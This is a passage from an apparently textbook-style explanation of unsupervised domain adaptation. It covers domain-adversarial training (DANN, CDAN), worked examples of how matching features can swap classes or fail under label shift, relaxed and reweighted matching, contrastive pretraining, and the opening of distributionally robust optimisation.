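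Ben-David and colleagues measured how different two domains look with the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. The distance is 0 if the classifier is right half the time and 2 if it is always right. To estimate ε in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues pooled the features from both domains and split them in half. They trained linear classifiers with a range of settings on one half and used the lowest error on the other half.

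The value of 1 − 2ε depends on which domain classifiers one tries. In the four-cell example, a domain classifier that labels B and C as target is wrong on 20% of each domain, so 1 − 2ε is 0.6, which equals the discrepancy. A domain classifier restricted to a single threshold can't isolate the middle of the line, so its lowest error is 35% and 1 − 2ε is only 0.3. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) describe a design that would be rich enough, with two copies of the label predictor followed by a small network that learns whether their outputs differ. Their experiments used ordinary fully connected layers instead, which they admitted was a somewhat arbitrary choice.

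A trained domain classifier may also perform worse than the best one in its class. A high error can therefore mean either that the features match across domains or that the classifier is too small or badly trained.

### Three networks and one objective

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and his co-authors has three parts. A feature extractor with weights θ_f turns an input into features. A label predictor with weights θ_y uses these features to predict a class, and a domain classifier with weights θ_d uses them to estimate the probability that the input came from the target domain. The feature extractor and label predictor together form an ordinary network.

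Let L_y be the average label loss on the source examples. Let L_d be the loss of the domain classifier, averaged over each domain and added up. Both are cross-entropy losses, which charge −log p when the network gives probability p to the right answer. The objective is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − β · L_d(θ_f, θ_d).

The weight β sets the trade-off between the two losses. (Ganin and his co-authors call it λ, which here already stands for the combined error in the older bound.) Training aims for a saddle point, where E is at a minimum over θ_f and θ_y and at a maximum over θ_d. Maximising E over θ_d minimises L_d, so the domain classifier is as good as it can be for the current features. The features keep L_y low and L_d high.

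Adversarial training works only if the domain classifier keeps learning. If the classifier were fixed, the feature extractor could maximise the classifier's loss by swapping the two domains' features, so that every answer is wrong. The domains would still be perfectly distinguishable, because reversing the answers would make them all correct. A classifier that keeps training would soon learn to reverse them.

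### One training step

Standard neural network software only minimises a loss. Ganin and Lempitsky got around this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer has no weights of its own and returns its input unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, when the software computes how the loss depends on each weight, the layer multiplies the gradient by −β.

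1. Draw a batch of 128 inputs, half of them labelled source examples and half unlabelled target inputs, and compute the features of all of them.
2. Compute L_y from the source half and L_d from the whole batch.
3. Propagate both gradients backwards, through the reversal layer in the case of L_d, and update the weights with learning rate r:

θ_y ← θ_y − r · ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − r · ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − r · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − β · ∂L_d/∂θ_f).

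This differs from training one network on two tasks only in the minus sign in front of β. The software should minimise the sum L_y + L_d, because the reversal layer already supplies that minus sign. Ganin and colleagues put a second minus sign in front of the domain loss in their combined formula. Implemented as printed, the formula would train the domain classifier to fail and the features to separate the domains. The 2014 paper has the correct plus sign.

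Suppose the domain classifier uses a single feature f and gives the probability 1/(1 + exp(−uf)) that an input is from the target, with u = 1. A target input with f = 2 gets a probability of 0.88. The gradient of its loss with respect to f is −0.12, so ordinary training would increase f and make the input easier to recognise as a target. With β = 1, the reversal layer changes the gradient to +0.12, so f decreases. For a source input with f = −2, the signs are reversed and f increases. Their feature values move closer together, while the update to u makes the domain classifier more sensitive to the remaining difference.

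If u is 5 instead, the domain classifier gives each input's correct domain a probability close to 1, and the gradient on f falls to about 0.0002. The features hardly move, although the domains are as far apart as before. One remedy is to train the features on the domain loss with the domain labels swapped, which gives a strong gradient here. Ganin and Lempitsky tried it and saw no significant improvement.

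At the start of training, the domain classifier is untrained and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and his co-authors therefore raised β gradually:

β = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the share of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the features, and the domain classifier learns at full speed throughout. The learning rate falls from 0.01 to about 0.0017 over the same period. After training, one discards the domain classifier and uses the other two parts on target inputs.

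These updates are not guaranteed to converge to a saddle point, although Ganin and colleagues write that they do. For example, suppose the objective is a · b, and one update changes a to lower it while the other changes b to raise it. The pair then circles the saddle point at zero and slowly moves away from it. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) still describes DANN with the schedule above. It warns that the method can be sensitive to the schedule and to the relative capacity of the networks, and can perform worse than training on the source alone.

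Without target labels, a learner also has no direct way to choose β or the size of the networks. For their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a model from source to target, used it to label the target inputs, and then ran the same algorithm from these self-labelled inputs back to the source. They scored each choice of settings by the second model's error on held-out source labels.

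### DANN's original results

The experiments date from 2014 and 2015 and used networks that were small by later standards. In the first, the source was two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, and the target was the same figure rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but made errors on the target. With adversarial training, the same network classified every point in both domains correctly.

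On real text the gain was much smaller. Ganin and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, and the task was to tell reviews of four or five stars from the rest. Each of the 12 source-target pairs of product types had 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN beat the same network without the domain classifier on nine pairs, lost on two and tied on one. The probability that DANN was the better method was 0.87 according to a statistical test, but average accuracy over the 12 pairs was 76.3% with DANN and 76.1% without the domain classifier.

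They then repeated the test on features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns from unlabelled reviews in both domains by reconstructing them from corrupted copies. The average rose to 80.3% for the ordinary network and 81.3% for DANN, so the new features alone added about four points and adversarial training added one more. But the autoencoder's features also had a larger proxy A-distance than the raw data, as other researchers had already noticed, which means they made the domains easier to tell apart. This is strictly consistent with the theory, because better features can lower the source error and λ by more than they raise the distance, though Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to contradict it. The result does show that good transfer doesn't require a small distance.

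DANN did much better on images of digits and traffic signs. MNIST contains handwritten digits on a plain background, and MNIST-M contains the same digits blended with patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. The synthetic digits and signs are computer-generated imitations of those in SVHN and GTSRB. The table gives accuracy on the target domain.

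| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% | 56% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% | 46% |

(The paper prints 52.9% in the first row of the last column, but the accuracies it reports give 56%.) Subspace alignment, an older method that matches the main directions of variation in the two sets of features, raised accuracy by less than five points on three of the tasks and lowered it slightly on the synthetic digits.

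DANN failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy was about 25% with or without it. The features of the two domains were strongly separated in a network trained on MNIST, and much more mixed in one trained on the more varied SVHN. Adversarial training therefore seems to have worked best where the features already overlapped. The gains also differed between the two papers. From SVHN to MNIST, Ganin and Lempitsky had reported a rise of 12 points, from 59.2% to 71.1%, compared with 19 points in the other paper.

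The last set of image tests used Office-31, which has pictures of 31 kinds of office objects from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Starting from AlexNet, a network pretrained on ImageNet, DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% on the hardest of three tasks, from Amazon to webcam. On the other two tasks, which moved between the two cameras, the source-only network already scored 96.1% and 97.8%, and DANN reached 96.4% and 99.2%. Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on the same unlabelled images it had trained on, so these figures don't show how well it handles new target images. They also used adversarial training to match pictures of the same pedestrian across different camera networks, and it improved the results on all eight pairs of datasets.

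### When the classes are swapped

A domain classifier compares only the overall distributions of features. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, each domain is half cats and half dogs, and the feature extractor outputs a single number. It maps source cats to −1 and source dogs to +1, but target cats to +1 and target dogs to −1. Half the inputs in each domain are then at −1 and half at +1, so no domain classifier can beat 50% accuracy and the proxy A-distance is zero. A label predictor that answers "cat" at −1 and "dog" at +1 makes no errors on the source but is wrong on every target input.

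The older bound still holds here but is vacuous, because the source and target errors of any label predictor on these features add up to 100%, which makes λ equal to 1. λ depends on target labels, and nothing DANN measures would reveal the problem. Reverse validation could miss it too, because a second swap on the way back to the source would restore the correct labels.

The domain classifier can't detect that the classes are swapped between domains because they are equally common. If 70% of the inputs in each domain were cats, 70% of the source inputs but only 30% of the target inputs would be at −1. A domain classifier could then reach an error of 30%, and training would push the features away from the swap.

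### Conditioning on predictions

Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, tried to prevent such mismatches by also giving the domain classifier the label predictor's output. They note that features in classification form several clusters, at least one for each class, and that adversarial training may match only some of them. The two distributions may still differ even when the domain classifier can only guess.

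The conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) of Long and colleagues gives its domain classifier the outer product f ⊗ g, where f is the list of features and g is the list of class probabilities from the label predictor. This product is a table with one row per feature and one column per class, and each entry is a feature multiplied by a class probability. If the predictions are certain, the average of the "cat" column is the average feature list of the inputs classified as cats, multiplied by their share of the data. Long and colleagues leave this share out of their explanation, but it matters when the class frequencies differ between S and T, because the average tables then differ even if cats look the same in both domains.

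Concatenating the features f and the class predictions g would give only the average of each and lose how the features vary with the class. Long and colleagues tested this on two Office-31 tasks and reported that it was unsuccessful.

Conditioning cannot detect the swap in the example above. The label predictor computes g from f, so if the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, the pairs (f, g) do too. Inputs at −1 are predicted to be "cat" in both domains, and only the true target labels would show the difference.

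Conditioning can help when the features differ in a way that the domain classifier fails to pick up. Suppose there are two features:

| Input | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Source cat | −1 | −1 |
| Source dog | +1 | +1 |
| Target cat | −1 | +1 |
| Target dog | +1 | −1 |

Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both domains. If the domain classifier is a logistic regression, as in the smallest version of DANN, the best it can do is give every input a probability of 50%. Suppose the label predictor relies on the second feature, so it is right on every source input and wrong on every target input. The first feature, multiplied by +1 if the prediction is "dog" and by −1 if it is "cat", is then +1 for every source input and −1 for every target input. This signed feature is a difference of two entries in the outer product f ⊗ g, so a logistic regression on f ⊗ g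 separates the domains perfectly.

A domain classifier with a hidden layer could learn the same product from f alone, so conditioning makes the mismatch easier to find but adds no information. The feature extractor can remove the mismatch by dropping either feature, and the unlabelled target inputs give no reason to prefer dropping one over the other. If it drops the second, the label predictor has to use the first and predicts correctly on the target. If it drops the first, the exact swap from the earlier example remains.

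### Random projections and entropy weights

The outer product can be very large. With 2,048 features and 31 classes it has 63,488 entries. When there are more than 4,096, Long and colleagues replace it with

(1/√d) · (R_f f) ⊙ (R_g g),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. R_f and R_g are matrices of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn once and then kept fixed, and d is the chosen length of the result. The approximation preserves how similar two examples are. For the full outer product, the inner product of two examples is the inner product of their features times that of their predictions. Each random row gives an estimate of this number that is correct on average, and combining d of them reduces the noise.

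Conditioning on a prediction is risky if the prediction is barely better than a guess. Long and colleagues therefore weight each example in the domain loss by 1 + exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ g log g. A fully confident prediction has an entropy of 0 and a weight of 2. If the probabilities are equal over 31 classes, the weight is 1.03, so an uncertain example still counts about half as much as a confident one. Long and colleagues report that exp(−H) was close to 1 for correct predictions on their data and much smaller for wrong ones. That may not hold under a larger shift. The plant-disease network of Xiang and colleagues still made confident predictions on field images, although they were mostly wrong. Entropy weights would also not correct swapped classes, because the label predictor can be fully confident in every wrong label.

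A training step is otherwise the same as in DANN, including the schedule for β, but the reversed gradient also reaches the label predictor through g. Long and colleagues justify the method with a version of the older bound that keeps the label predictor fixed and compares it with one other model at a time. A domain classifier that receives both f and g can represent whether that other model would disagree with g. This bound also contains λ, which neither CDAN nor DANN can measure.

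### CDAN's original results

Long and colleagues tested CDAN on Office-31 and two other image collections. ImageCLEF-DA has 12 classes that three public datasets share. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. The table shows average target accuracy with a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Source only | DANN | CDAN | CDAN with entropy weights |
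|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 76.1% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 87.7% |
| ImageCLEF-DA | 80.7% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Office-Home | 46.1% | 57.6% | 63.8% | 65.8% |

CDAN's results were among the best at the time. In the transfer from Amazon to webcam pictures, accuracy rose from 68.4% without adaptation to 94.1% with CDAN and entropy weights. Accuracy improved less in transfers from the two cameras to Amazon pictures, where GTA, which also generates images, was still more accurate. On Office-31, the full outer product averaged 87.7%, compared with 87.0% and 86.4% for two kinds of random projection.

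CDAN's lead over DANN was largest on Office-Home. Long and colleagues suggest that with more classes, matching only the overall distributions is less likely to produce features that suit the classification task. The result fits the argument about mismatched classes, but Office-Home also had the lowest source-only accuracy and so the most room to improve.

Long and colleagues copied many of their baseline figures from earlier papers, so the comparisons are less exact than they look. For AlexNet on the Amazon-to-webcam task, they report the same 73.0% accuracy for DANN as Ganin and colleagues. But they give a source-only accuracy of 61.6%, while Ganin and colleagues give 64.2%, so DANN's gain is 11.4 points in the first paper and 8.8 in the second. The choice of pretrained network mattered about as much as adaptation did. On Office-31, ResNet-50 without adaptation averaged 76.1%, while AlexNet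 with DANN averaged 74.3%.

Long and colleagues also tested CDAN with entropy weights on three digit tasks and on VisDA-2017, where the source images are renderings of 3D models and the target images are photographs. It averaged 94.3% on the digit tasks and reached 70.0% on VisDA-2017, slightly ahead of the best competing methods, which had 94.2% and 69.5%. Long and colleagues give no source-only accuracy for these tasks, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the performance came from adaptation.

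### Recent uses

Researchers still use both methods, often to train on simulated or cheap data in place of real data. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies CDAN with entropy weights to quantum data. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained networks on simulated radiation spectra and compared seven ways of adapting them to measured ones. Domain-adversarial training was one of the two most consistent. The other, which is simpler because it needs no second network, minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two sets of features. It raised accuracy from 75.4% to 90.4% on one set of measured spectra.

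Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adapt the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. Data on human preferences are plentiful for some kinds of text and scarce for others. Instead of a domain classifier, Wu and Choudhury train a function to score each text's features so that the average source score exceeds the average target score by as much as possible. A penalty limits how steeply the score can change. Under such a limit, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the source features would have to move to match the target features. The language model then adjusts its features to reduce this difference. When the domains don't overlap at all, the Wasserstein distance still changes with the features, whereas the gradient from a very confident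 domain classifier fades.

In one test, the source data were English questions and answers from Reddit, labelled with people's preferences between answers, and the targets were Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Adversarial training raised the share of answer pairs that the model ranked correctly from 62.1% to 66.1%, averaged over nine combinations of language and forum. This was about the same as for a model trained on target preferences. The case was favourable because the researchers machine-translated the same kind of data and the preferences stayed the same.

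Adversarial training did less well when Wu and Choudhury trained on ratings of short argument fragments and tested on long student essays. It raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, but two simpler methods that added a text-prediction loss reached 0.562 and 0.558. Training on scored essays gave 0.855, so adversarial training closed only about a seventh of the gap.

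## When does matching the domains make things worse?

A model with a low source error and matching features in both domains can still have a high target error, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed with a small example in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*. The argument for adversarial training relies on those two properties leading to a low target error.

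### Identical features with reversed labels

Suppose the source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 from −1/2 to 3/2 and 0 elsewhere, so one rule labels both domains perfectly. If the feature extractor adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones, the features are uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, and no domain classifier can do better than guessing. However, the correct label is now 1 for features above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Any label predictor that uses these features is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other at each feature value. Its source and target error rates add up to 100%, so a label predictor that is perfect on the source gets every target input wrong.

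The feature extractor has swapped the classes, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. Here we can also work out the target error without the feature extractor. Suppose the learner picks an interval on the original line and predicts 1 inside it. An interval that classifies the source correctly must start at −1/2 and reach at least to 0, and every such interval has a target error of at most 50%. Matching the domains therefore raised the worst-case target error from 50% to 100%.

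A different feature extractor would have solved the task. If it still adds 1 to source inputs but maps each target input x to 2 − x, the features match just as well, and the label is 1 above 1/2 in both domains. Both feature extractors allow zero source error and leave the domain classifier guessing, so nothing the learner can measure favours the good one. (A constant feature extractor would also match the domains, but its high source error would give it away.)

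### What happens to the bound

In the older bound, the discrepancy for intervals on the original line is 1, because two intervals can agree on the whole source and disagree on the whole target. The best combined error, λ, is 0. On the matched features, the discrepancy is 0 and λ is 1. Matching therefore raises λ by as much as it lowers the discrepancy, and only the discrepancy can be measured during training.

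Something similar can happen with any feature extractor. Fixing the features restricts H to the hypotheses that use them. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out that this restriction can never raise the discrepancy or lower λ.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Under covariate shift that difference is zero on the inputs, but for matching to be safe the rules also have to agree on the features, and they may not. If several inputs share a feature value, the probability of label 1 at that value is an average over them. Suppose two inputs, one with label 1 and one with label 0, share a value, and the first makes up 90% of the cases there in the source but 10% in the target. The probability of label 1 at that value is then 0.9 in the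 source and 0.1 in the target, although each input has the same label in both domains.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), domain-adversarial training is appropriate when some representation keeps the label information and discards what distinguishes the domains. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The feature extractor that maps x to 2 − x meets it, but training can still find the one that reverses the labels. *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) calls for an extra constraint to keep the target features discriminative. Keeping the target classes separable would rule out features that blur them together, but not the reversal, because a cut at 1/2 still separates the target classes perfectly. A critic that receives only the matched features would not detect the reversal either, because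 it can't agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target.

### Lost information and missing support

Johansson and colleagues separate what a learner can check from what it can't:

R(h; T) ≤ weighted source loss + M · (support gap) + η.

Here M is the largest possible loss. The source loss gets the usual importance weight, T/S, where the source density of the features is at least some chosen ε, and a weight of 1 elsewhere. The support gap is the total amount by which T exceeds S where the source density is below ε. The last term, η, depends on target labels and is the extra target loss that arises because the same feature value goes with different labels in the two domains.

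In the four-cell example, if each cell is its own feature value and ε is 0.1, the support gap and η are both zero. The bound then equals each model's true error, which is 0 for the correct model and 0.4 for the faulty one. The discrepancy for the same data is 0.6, because it counts any difference in frequency, even where the source has plenty of examples. If the source contains no examples from B or C, the support gap is 0.8. In the interval example, the first two terms are zero and η is 1.

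A reversible feature extractor, which gives every input its own feature value, makes η zero. But it can't make two domains overlap if they have no inputs in common, and making such domains overlap is usually the reason for matching features. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising features from which a decoder can't reconstruct the input. The penalty could fail if the decoder has access to the domain label. In the interval example, such a decoder would recover every input by subtracting 1 from source features and adding 1 to target features.

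In their experiments, the source was MNIST and the target was MNIST with progressively more digit classes removed. Training on the source alone should work well, because the source covers everything in the target. DANN's target error rose steadily as more classes were removed. When the target was MNIST-M instead, DANN helped at first but eventually did no better than source-only training. They then kept DANN's features and retrained only the label predictor, using target labels. The resulting network performed nearly as well as one trained entirely on target labels. The features therefore still separated the target digits, and most of the damage seems to have come from matching target digits to the wrong source digits.

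### Different class proportions

Suppose 50% of source labels and 90% of target labels are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any label predictor that uses them predicts "positive" at the same rate q in both. Its source error is at least |q − 0.5| and its target error is at least |0.9 − q|, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4. A model that is perfect on the source has q = 0.5, so its target accuracy is at most 60%.

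Zhao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind:

R(h; S) + R(h; T) ≥ ½ · (d_Y − d_Z)², provided that d_Y is at least d_Z.

Here d_Y is the distance between the two label distributions and d_Z is the distance between the two feature distributions. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With 50% and 90% positive labels and a perfect match, the theorem's lower bound on the sum of the errors is only 0.07, much weaker than the bound from the simple argument. The simple argument also extends to imperfect matches. If the best possible domain classifier has an error of 45%, the rates of positive answers can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so the errors still add up to at least 0.3.

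Matching can still do harm when the class proportions are equal. In the interval example, half the labels in each domain are positive, so both arguments give a lower limit of zero, yet the errors add up to 100%.

CDAN has the same problem. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) extend the theorem to CDAN and to any number of classes. CDAN's domain classifier also receives the predictions, so a perfect match again makes the prediction rates equal. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) has a related theorem for models that train on several labelled domains and then face a new one. If the class proportions differ between the training domains, forcing the features to match raises the combined loss on them. Anyone training such a model has labels for all the domains being matched, so they could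 at least measure the increase.

In *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019), Wu, Kaushik and colleagues tested the same proportions on artificial data, with one bell-shaped cluster per class in each domain. Source-only training reached 89.4% accuracy on the target, while DANN reached only 59.1%, just under the 60% limit. When the target classes were also balanced, DANN scored above 99%.

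Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four tasks using real digit images from MNIST, SVHN and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Target accuracy rose quickly and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. The class proportions of these collections differ, so the theorem gives reason to expect this fall, but the fall alone does not show that the difference caused it.

### Relaxing the match

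Wu and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, that the density of target features is nowhere more than c times the density of source features. In the example where 50% of source labels and 90% of target labels are positive, c must be at least 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to allow a perfect model. In one version of the method, the domain classifier ranks the source examples in each batch by how much they look like target inputs. Only the top 1/c of them count towards the domain loss, so the remaining source examples don't need counterparts in the target.

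This version reached 99.9% accuracy on the artificial data. The table shows its accuracy on real digits with c = 5. The source always had equal numbers of all ten digits.

| Source → target | Target digits | Source only | DANN | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | all | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
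| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS → MNIST | all | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

DANN helped when the target contained all ten digits but hurt in three of the four tests where it contained only five. With c = 5, the relaxed match beat source-only training in every test, though sometimes only slightly. That choice of c was lucky. Each of the five digits is twice as common in the target as in the source, so c = 2 should be enough, but with c = 2 or c = 3 the method scored only about 49% on USPS digits 5–9, ten points below source-only training. Without target labels, there is no obvious way to detect this failure.

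Relaxing the match also doesn't prevent reversed labels, because any features that match exactly satisfy the weaker requirement too. It also allows new mistakes. For example, if both domains are half cats and half dogs and c is 2, the feature extractor can map every target animal onto the source dogs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a good match even when one exists, and describe this as an open problem for all domain-adversarial methods.

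They do prove a guarantee under further assumptions. The target inputs must form connected clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping the source. The feature extractor must be continuous and keep the source classes a fixed distance apart. Such an extractor can't split a connected cluster across the gap between the classes, so the part that overlaps the source determines the label of the rest. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium-sized and large ones. The guarantee would not cover a shift from drawings to photographs, where the domains hardly overlap.

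### Correcting the class proportions

Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead correct for the difference in class proportions. They weight each source example in the domain loss by the proportion of its class in the target divided by the proportion in the source. If 50% of source labels and 90% of target labels are positive, positive source examples get a weight of 1.8 and negative ones 0.2, so the weighted source has the same class proportions as the target. The method assumes generalised label shift, which means that within each class the features (rather than the inputs) have the same distribution in both domains.

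The true weights depend on target labels, so the method estimates them by solving b = Cw, the first section's equation for correcting label shift. It keeps the weights non-negative and updates the estimate after every pass through the data. The estimate is reliable only if the features already satisfy generalised label shift, which is the goal of training.

Re-estimating the weights can therefore return the same wrong values. Suppose unweighted training has produced perfectly matched features and no source errors. The model then classifies half of the target inputs as positive, although 90% of them are positive. C has 0.5 for each class on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both entries of b are 0.5, so the estimated weights are 1 and 1, as if the class proportions had not changed. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that whenever the weighted features match and the source error is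 zero, the estimated weights equal the ones used in training, whether or not those are correct.

They also prove that matching with the true weights produces generalised label shift if each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same in both domains, but this condition already rules out the swap.

In experiments, the correction beat DANN on all 100 artificial digit tasks with different class proportions and CDAN on 94 of them, with average gains of 6.6 and 2.3 points. The researchers also created larger shifts by removing 70% of the source examples from half of the classes. Target accuracy on VisDA-2017 was then 49.0% without adaptation, 52.9% with DANN and 60.2% with the correction. On Office-Home, the figures were 51.3%, 51.8% and 57.6%. Using the true weights added another two or three points. All these figures are the best test accuracy at any point in training,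 which no one could identify without target labels.

These experiments are also the best evidence that unequal proportions caused DANN's decline. On the digit tasks with larger shifts, DANN's accuracy fell as training went on, but the weighted version kept improving. Weighting only the domain loss with the true weights raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the label loss raised it to 84.5%.

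### Transfer without matching features

The autoencoder results on Amazon reviews showed that good transfer doesn't require features that match across domains. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied contrastive pretraining, which doesn't try to match the domains. It takes unlabelled images from both domains and randomly alters them, for example by cropping them or changing their colours. A network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar features, and versions of different images different features. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on source labels only.

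Their explanation depends on how easily these changes make one kind of image look like another. Suppose the source consists of sketches of clocks and butterflies, and the target of photographs of them. Apart from a constant, three features can describe the four kinds of image:

| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | + | + | − | − |
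| Class | + | − | + | − |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + |

Suppose the network has room for only two of the three features. It keeps the ones that altered versions of the same image are most likely to share. Suppose also that two versions have the same class and domain with a relative frequency of 6, differ only in domain with a frequency of 3, differ only in class with 2, and differ in both with 1. A feature's score is the total frequency of the cases where it has the same sign for both versions, minus the total frequency of the other cases. The class feature scores 6 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 6, the domain feature scores 4 and the mixed feature 2, so the network drops the mixed feature. A label predictor trained on sketches then uses the class feature, which is also right for photographs. The domains remain perfectly distinguishable, which does no harm because a separate feature encodes the difference.

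If the frequencies are instead 6, 1, 3 and 2, the class feature scores only 2, the domain feature 6 and the mixed feature 4. The network drops the class feature, so a label predictor trained on sketches has to use the mixed one, which gives the wrong label for every photograph. Transfer therefore requires that altering an image is more likely to change only its domain than to change both domain and class, and also more likely to change only its class than to change both. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for many classes, with a random graph connecting the images.

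The table shows target accuracy when every method used the same strong image alterations. DomainNet has pictures in several styles, and Living-17 and Entity-30 are adaptation tasks made from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Source only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (12 pairs) | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
| Living-17 | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
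| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

Pretraining beat DANN on three of the four benchmarks, even though its features made the domains easier to tell apart. On DomainNet, a domain classifier was wrong about 8% of the time with pretrained features and 14% with DANN's. DANN's features were thus far from domain-invariant, so its success there doesn't show that invariance helps. The alterations raised source-only accuracy on DomainNet from 26.7% to 37.7%, a larger gain than DANN then added.

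Shen and colleagues estimated the frequencies on real images and found that their condition held on Living-17 and DomainNet. A formula with two fitted parameters explained 78% of the variation in pretraining's accuracy across the 12 DomainNet pairs, after allowing for how hard each target was. With only 12 pairs, this is suggestive at best. In a more direct test, they pretrained on only the Living-17 images whose domain was easiest to identify, which removed the images that link the two domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. However, estimating the frequencies requires the target images' classes, so a learner without target labels can't check the condition in advance.

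## What does distributionally robust optimisation protect against?

The adaptation methods described so far all use data from the target, usually unlabelled inputs. Sometimes no such data are available yet. For example, a company can't collect images from clinics that will only buy its diagnostic model next year. DRO trains a model for unseen targets by minimising the largest expected loss over an uncertainty set of distributions close to the source.

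The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so later researchers turned to sets of distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2021) studies such sets as a protection against distribution shift.

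### The worst target within a radius

Duchi and Namkoong measure how far a distribution T is from the source with an f-divergence:

D(T‖S) = Σ S(x, y) · f(T(x, y)/S(x, y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The learner chooses a radius ρ and then looks for the model h with the lowest worst-case loss,

R_ρ(h) = max R(h; T), over all T with D(T‖S) ≤ ρ.

If the real target is within the radius, the model's expected loss on it is at most R_ρ(h). This bound doesn't apply to targets outside the radius. Even within the radius, DRO may do worse than ERM on a target that isn't the worst one.

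The ratio w = T/S is the weight used in importance weighting. In importance weighting, a known target determines the weights, while DRO uses whichever permitted weights make the model's loss largest. The weights apply to pairs of input and label, so the uncertainty set can include label shift and subpopulation shift as well as covariate shift. It includes a change in the labelling rule only if the same inputs sometimes have the new label in the source. If every source image of some kind is labelled "healthy", no reweighting can produce one labelled "diseased".

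One common choice is the chi-square divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)². In the four-cell example, the weights average 1 and their squares average 3.25, so the divergence of T from S is ½ · (3.25 − 1) = 1.125.

For the chi-square divergence, the worst-case loss often has a simple formula. The weights average 1, so the weighted loss equals the ordinary average plus the covariance between the weights and the losses. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the radius limits the variance of the weights to 2ρ. Hence

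R_ρ(h) ≤ R(h; S) + √(2ρ · variance of the loss on S),

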